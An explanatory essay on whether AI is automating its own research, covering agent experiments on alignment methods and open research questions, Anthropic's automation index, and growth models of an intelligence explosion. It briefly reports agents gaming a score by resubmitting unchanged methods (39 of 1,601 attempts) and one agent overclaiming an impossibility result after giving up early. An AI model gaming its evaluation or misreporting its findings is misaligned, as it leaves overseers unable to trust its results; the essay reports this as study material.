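The intern needs a good deal of supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' tasks succeeded, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't distinguish trivial reminders from ideas that saved the project. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its researchers had far more computing power than in 2025, so the increase may not be entirely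 due to AI.

AI does best when people have already decided how to score an experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0, for what the weak model could do alone, to 100 per cent, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

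In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the same approach more broadly, on ten kinds of bad model behaviour, including deceiving users, agreeing with their false beliefs and inventing facts. For each, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would reduce the behaviour in a small model.

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Separate software tested the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score where all five agents could see it. The agents never saw the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

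The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model went from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, it had closed half the gap to 100. Chen and colleagues combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values before taking a root. A method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth therefore scored zero, so agents could not succeed by concentrating on the easy tests. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

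The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about, and the benefit carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, so it is unlikely that they had merely learned to pass particular tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven problems, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues do not treat this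 as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The agents did not try a very wide range of methods. Of their methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98 per cent trained the model on its own better answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. Copies of the same AI researcher do seem to favour similar ideas, though in this case that did not stop them improving. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those results. In most of these cases, agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

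In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent in simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet was optimising for the ten behaviours the test measured, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover many others. Even so, a model had done a useful part of the work of training a more capable one, which recursive self-improvement requires.

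### Choosing what to study

At both companies, people still decide what is worth studying. OpenAI states this directly and finds that high-level planning makes up a very small share of the text its agents produce. That small share is weak evidence by itself, because choosing a project takes far fewer words than carrying it out.

Anthropic has tried to measure AI models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether each model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were judged better 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the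 figure was 64 per cent.

The researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases, so there was plenty of room to do better. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement between models may well be real, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole research question instead of a single decision. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

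Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus additional credits for experiments, and could search the web, start other agents to help and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas received 2 and the paper on tables received 1. The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Human help was limited to logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

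The original authors also thought that the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own. The agents went wrong in how they tested them. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on tests with small or artificial datasets. It had 110 hours left, but instead of resuming the search, it wrote a paper arguing that no working method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

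The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later named. But it listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days, but the quality of the research was similar.

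Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit something, so they could not report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These are reasons not to generalise too far, but the low grades were not borderline, and the researchers have released much of the material for others to judge.

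### Why a clear score helped

The agents in both experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why they did well for Chen and colleagues and badly for Kirgis and colleagues. A more likely explanation is that the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could use benchmarks to judge much of their work, while the other agents had to rely on their own judgment.

An agent with a numerical score doesn't need to know why an idea failed. If each attempt takes little time and compute, it can try another idea, keep whichever scores higher and repeat this 150 times, even if most of the ideas are poor. An agent with an open question has to decide whether an idea failed because it was wrong or because the experiment was too small, and it gets no immediate sign if it decides badly. It can't learn this from a verdict of "weak reject" either. If it gives up the best idea on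 the first day, it won't recover that idea through five more days of competent engineering.

The experiments also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues used five agents that shared results and asked them only to improve on an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked a single main agent for a publishable discovery. A fairer test would give the same agents the same problem with and without a score.

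A score also has to measure the right thing. Amazon's agents needed the leaderboard to discover that their internal test had become misleading. *G-CAST* (2026), a November paper on shopping agents, points out that most automated methods optimise for a fixed task, but users' needs can change and make both the training data and the score obsolete. Some research may have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in such work people and agents could miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong result.

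How much this weakness matters depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, AI could take over most of the work without learning to choose good questions. But someone still has to decide which of many possible fixes to test at full scale, where a single trial can take weeks and running 150 of them isn't feasible.

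### How much of the whole

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI R&D is automated overall. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Most of the work now falls between AL3 and AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3, "collaborates", as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

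In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement. Anthropic said Claude was not operating fully autonomously in any area the company measured (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

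The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may have been more sudden than the improvement in Claude's ability. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have moved them all across it within a few months. The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, and that share could be high even if the remaining tasks determined how fast the company progressed.

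Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. The models may have overstated Claude's role, or missed decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could independently rate a sample of the same work and ask the people who did it what the records left out.

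## When improvements compound and when they fade

Even if Claude led all of Anthropic's AI research instead of 26 per cent of it, each new model could still take longer to arrive than the last. Progress speeds up only if a better AI system speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Researchers model these two effects with equations, mostly borrowed from the economics of growth, and much of the disagreement is about which numbers to put in them.

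### The simplest equation

Let A be the capability of an AI system, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r is an elasticity, so when A is 1 per cent higher, A rises about r per cent faster.

A system that has already doubled has twice as far to go to double again, but it moves 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

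| r | Length of successive doublings (months) | A after 5 years | A after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 9 times | 15 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32 times | 128 times |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 183 times | about 137,000 times |

At r = 0.5 progress never stops, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, infinitely many doublings take 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + ... = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. The curve has a vertical asymptote at that point, where the formula gives infinite capability.

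After two years, the three systems have reached 3.3, 4 and 4.5 times their original capability. Nobody can measure capability well enough to reliably tell them apart at that point, although they differ enormously five years later.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who works through the mathematics in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach the asymptote. People who use such formulas usually expect them to fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capabilities, and then to fail as some limit takes effect. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares this to an invasive species, which spreads faster and faster until it has filled its territory. It is hard to know how far capabilities can grow before they reach such a limit.

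### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Ord shows how r can come out of a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The other two letters represent problems that arise as research grows.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Copies of one AI model may be especially prone to this, as the similar methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggest. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as developers put more agents and compute on a problem, which would mean a low λ.

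β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. With β at 0.5, they manage about 71 per cent of their previous growth rate.

If L stays fixed, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. The chip industry avoided this by hiring ever more researchers. AI might avoid it by supplying them. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, the amount of research labour a developer gets from each unit of computing power. The number of researchers is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

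dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this reduces to the simplest equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 1.62 times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 1.41, but it still ends up 15 per cent higher than before, and r is 1.2. If β were 1.2, this difficulty would divide the growth rate by 2.3, more than cancelling the gain from the larger workforce, and r would be 0.5.

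Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also use research to make them cleverer. But the bound applies only to labour. Even with unlimited computing power, he says, current methods might not produce systems that do well on tasks without a clean score, which is the kind of task Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at.

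### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also use r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but for the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research effort put into it doubles. In Jones's terms, this corresponds to λ ÷ β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, their r is 1.4 and Ord's is 1.2. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, so anyone who confuses them will misjudge the curve's speed but not its direction.

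Their ratio is also the loop gain if AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. In that case, software that is 1 per cent better supplies 1 per cent more research labour, and that labour eventually improves the software by a further percentage equal to the ratio.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. One system takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, and the same computers can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the next doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates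 only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time.

For real values, they turned mostly to Epoch AI's estimates of how much research it had taken to make various kinds of software more efficient:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
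| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply the benefits of better training, such as better software around the model, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains all came while researchers were also getting more computing power.

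These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences the argument depends on. The final range runs from half the threshold (0.5) to twice the threshold (2). Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At 0.5, the next doublings take two, four and eight months. At 2, they take three weeks, then two weeks, and the curve reaches its asymptote less than three and a half months after full automation. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion from software alone at least decently likely. That is a reasonable reading of their evidence, but someone who gave less weight to the upward adjustments could reasonably call it unlikely.

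Progress could be fast even with a loop gain below 1. Eth and Davidson expect full automation to begin with a jump in speed, because the computing power used to train one frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025 and guess that the jump might cut this to one or two months. If the first doubling took one month and the ratio were 0.7, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but AI software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year.

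### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the simplest equation, anything that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity on some date. Ord's first result is that this comes from the choice of formula. Suppose instead that:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate now rises in proportion to the logarithm of A. Starting from 2, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 after equal intervals, each value the square of the one before. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at all times.

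Such a formula could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slightly as A grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord admits that few formulas produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote, and that a little duplicated effort could move a real process out of that range.

His general test is to add up the time needed for each small gain in A, all the way to infinity. If the total is finite, there is an asymptote. The total depends on how research behaves at every level of capability, including levels nobody has reached, so evidence that r is above 1 today favours an explosion, but not very strongly. Growth can also keep accelerating without an asymptote. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the next, and this pattern continued indefinitely, capability would be proportional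 to e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every t, though many people would take the first few months for the approach to an asymptote.

The choice of scale can also create an asymptote. An engineer might measure an AI system by its average running time between mistakes. When the system stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, but the percentage correct only reaches 100. The system could still be unable to do harder tasks or different kinds of tasks.

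### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if a model were constantly helping with its successor and the successor improved at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and test the successor first. Ord's second result is that there can be no asymptote unless the generation time, the time from one model to its successor, shrinks towards zero.

If each generation takes at least some minimum time and adds a finite amount of capability, capability remains finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations can come before it. This is true even if each step is bigger than the last. For example, if a new generation arrives every year and multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, the system is 32,768 times as capable after four years as it was at the start.

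A shrinking generation time has a different effect. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and, because they run on those computers, do the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third takes six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years. The same idea, with a first generation of 12 months, compares with a fixed generation time as follows:

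| Generation | Capability | Finished in month, at a fixed 12 months each | Finished in month, if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 times | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 times | 48 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 120 | 23.98 |

The right-hand column never passes month 24. Capability would reach infinity by then even if each generation added the same fixed amount instead of doubling. But this requires generation time to shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation took 12 ÷ n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

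Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains from redesigning it would probably run out soon. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can spend part of each gain in efficiency on speed. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could make training runs a third as long and still have ten times as much effective compute for the next model. That would shorten generation times a good deal, but it wouldn't let developers keep shortening them forever.

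If generations have a minimum length, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very quickly. Suppose the generations in the table halved in length until they reached one month, and every later one took a month. The system would complete 17 doublings in three years and become about 131,000 times as capable, compared with eight times with yearly generations. Showing that infinite growth is impossible is therefore a weak argument against an intelligence explosion.

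Ord guesses that such an episode would begin with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would then accelerate as AI shortens the loop, settle into a faster exponential when the loop can get no shorter, and level off as capability approaches some ceiling. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a related limit from a model like those epidemiologists use. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder to calculate a reproduction number for improvements. If this number is 1.5, an extra improvement leads to another that is 1.5 times as large after one cycle of the feedback loop. If each cycle takes six months, the effect of the extra improvement can't double in less than about ten months, however much research effort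 is added. With three-month cycles, the minimum is about five months.

In Burtsev's model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. A steep rise in capability therefore doesn't prove that improvements are amplifying one another, and a newly self-amplifying process may at first look like ordinary progress. Burtsev also finds that several companies can pass the threshold together when none does alone. If an improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 times as large at the same company and one 0.5 times as large at the other, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Since researchers change jobs and copy one another's methods, an estimate for a single company could miss some of the improvements that follow from its work.

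### Multiplying round the loop

The exponent r combines everything that affects research in a single number, which makes it hard to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) break r into parts that companies could measure. They draw each influence as an arrow with an elasticity, multiply the elasticities along each loop, and add the products. If the total is above 1, AI progress accelerates even with no increase in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

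Their basic model has two loops. Better methods affect how easily researchers find further methods, and they also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further methods. Suppose, purely for illustration, that methods which are 1 per cent better:

- directly raise the speed of discovery by 0.2 per cent;
- make AI 0.8 per cent more capable, while each 1 per cent of capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.5 per cent.

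If each 1 per cent of capability raises the speed of discovery by 0.5 per cent, the loop through AI contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and progress fades. If each 1 per cent raised the speed of discovery by 1.2 per cent instead, the total would be 0.96 + 0.2 = 1.16, and progress would accelerate. Progress can accelerate without AI doing all the research, and it may fail to accelerate even if AI does all of it.

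The earlier test for microwaves and lathes left out money. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate loop, in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these are used to make better AI. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, but they leave it out of their estimate because larger economic loops work more slowly.

They also distinguish the narrow capability that helps to improve algorithms from the broad capability that the rest of the economy needs. Self-improvement requires only the narrow kind. An AI system could improve rapidly at work that a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics, and so speed up its own development, while improving far less at work that is hard to score. Progress would then accelerate inside AI companies with little effect on the wider economy. The gap might not last, because a system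 built to optimise benchmarks could discover something that broadens its capability, such as a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

Even within AI research, progress may accelerate only briefly if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45 per cent. Making that process free would save only another 5 per cent of the original cost, so progress stalls unless AI also improves the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the programs that run on a chip already use half of its theoretical speed, better programs can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect short growth spurts of this kind.

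### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

To apply their condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three numbers, which together make up the loop gain:

1. The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
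2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They infer it from how scores rise with training compute.
3. The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which one extra point on the index raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The first two numbers determine how large the third has to be. Loop gain passes 1 if each point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's loop gain would pass 1 if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

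Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start, whereas Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which implies a loop gain of about 0.56. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, and they don't rule out that it could become self-sustaining in the near future.

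The answer moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Inputs | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' inputs | 0.56 |
| Productivity gain of 2 times instead of 4 | 0.28 |
| Productivity gain of 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| Gain of 4 times, but only in the third of research effort that staff supply | 0.19 |
| Gain of 4 times, half of it (a doubling) within the last 4 points | 1.1 for those points |
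| Gain of 4 times, with algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |

The lower productivity figures come from a survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Like Anthropic's figure, they are people's own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The adjustment for staff matters too, because research also needs computing power for experiments. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff supply a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies the total by only about 1.6.

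Two possible errors would make these estimates too low. The benefit per point is averaged over 16 points, which hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are also as high as tenfold a year, which would roughly double the return to research if effort had still only tripled. But effort may have grown faster than that lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

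If the adjustment for staff is right, the two upward corrections together raise loop gain only to about 0.8, which is still below 1. That supports the conclusion that the loop was not self-sustaining when Cunningham and colleagues wrote. But the adjustment assumes that AI helps only with the work staff do. An AI system that also chose much better experiments would get more out of the computing power, and its contribution would no longer be limited to a third.

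### Naam's factor of five to ten

Ramez Naam, who described Intel's feedback loop in 2010, was more sceptical in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026. He wrote that, on the best current data, AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That puts the present loop gain between 0.1 and 0.2. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but not to reach runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

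His range can be reconstructed from the values Cunningham and colleagues use. They suggest a second way to estimate the missing number that doesn't require asking people how productive they feel. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress, so an input that takes 10 per cent of the budget has an elasticity of about 0.1. The relevant input here is the inference compute a company uses for research, which is the computing power that runs finished models. Older evidence suggests that one extra point on the capability index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute.

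No company publishes the share of its research budget that goes to inference. If we assume 10 per cent, loop gain would be about 0.1 (0.1 × 0.15 × 6.5) at the lower value and about 0.2 at the higher one. The loop would then have to be five to ten times stronger to reach 1, as Naam says, though he may have used different inputs.

By the same calculation, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI before loop gain passed 1 at the higher value, and even the whole budget would not quite be enough at the lower value. This supports Naam's position better than the surveys do, but two of the inputs are weak. The first is the budget share, which may be changing quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to AI coding work must have been 1 per cent or less before its 100-fold increase, and it could now be large. The second is the exchange rate between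 a better model and more copies of a weaker one, which comes from a 2023 study and makes most sense for tasks that the weaker model can do given enough attempts. When a new model can do research that no number of older copies could, an extra point may be worth far more than 30 per cent.

Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in the other months. Based on benchmark scores, GPT-5.6 Sol should have reached about four hours. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain.

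These records are good evidence that AI research is harder to automate than benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence about loop gain. If a researcher has to step in once during a four-hour task, the attempt counts as a failure of autonomy, even though the AI may have saved the researcher most of an afternoon.

Both calculations date from September 2026, before METR published its November assessment of Anthropic, so they depend on surveys, public estimates and guessed budget shares. Researchers could put a better measurement of the gain in research productivity directly into the multiplication. With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs unchanged, a model 4.5 points ahead of its predecessor would have to double the company's research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

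## What could limit the loop: computing power, experiments and checking

A loop gain measured today may not last, because a better AI system speeds up only the work it does. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work of making a model, ten times faster than people did, while the other 20 per cent takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could not go more than 5 times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

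| Share of the work that stays slow | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A bottleneck also weakens the feedback. At first, making AI's part of the project 1 per cent faster makes the whole project about 0.8 per cent faster. Once AI works ten times faster, its part takes only 8 of the 28 days, and another 1 per cent makes the whole about 0.3 per cent faster. Once AI works 100 times faster, the same improvement makes the whole only about 0.04 per cent faster. Loop gain can therefore fall from above 1 to below it just because AI's part takes up less of the total time.

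The usual reply is that the slow share will shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology makes AI more efficient, so it can do more research with the same computing power. This moves a company across the table, towards a fixed limit. Better technology also makes AI more capable, which reduces the share of tasks that need a person. This moves the company down the table and raises the limit. If the human-only share halved every time the technology doubled, the limit would double each time. But the model leaves out experiments and training runs by design, and these can be slow even when no person is involved.

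Some limits cap the speed of research, some delay each cycle of the loop, and some would stop the loop until a company got more of the scarce resource. Even with a cap, progress can still be very fast for a while.

### From writing code to releasing it

Ordinary software development provides some of the best measurements of a bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves.

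Much of that gain did not carry through to releases. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, the extra coding led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases for the same study. The loss is large in both accounts, though its exact size differs.

By the arithmetic above, if writing code had been about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times faster would produce 1.3 times as many releases. Even instant coding would then raise releases by less than 60 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases to human bottlenecks later in production. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.25. When AI effort becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort,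 developers use only about 2.5 per cent more of it for each unit of human effort. An elasticity below 1 means that the two are complements, so more AI effort is of limited use without more human effort.

The study also found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use. The lack of growth in use probably matters less for AI companies, since a faster training program is useful to them even if no customer ever sees it. The losses between steps matter more. For example, Anthropic's engineers already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. At any given level of AI ability, the steps that need people limit the speed of the whole process, and that limit rises when AI takes over one of them.

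### Can more researchers make up for too few experiments?

AI could expand a company's research workforce far more than its computing power for experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that all those chips would be available to run them. Even so, leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, and they could not also increase their computing power for experiments thousands of times over.

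Extra researchers could save experiments by choosing them more carefully, or by designing small ones that reveal as much as large ones. But somebody eventually has to test an idea by training a model. How much the extra labour helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between labour and experiment compute. Economists often write research effort as:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

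K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If K stays fixed, research effort grows as follows:

| σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
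| 2 (substitutes) | 1.5 times | 4.3 times | 266 times |

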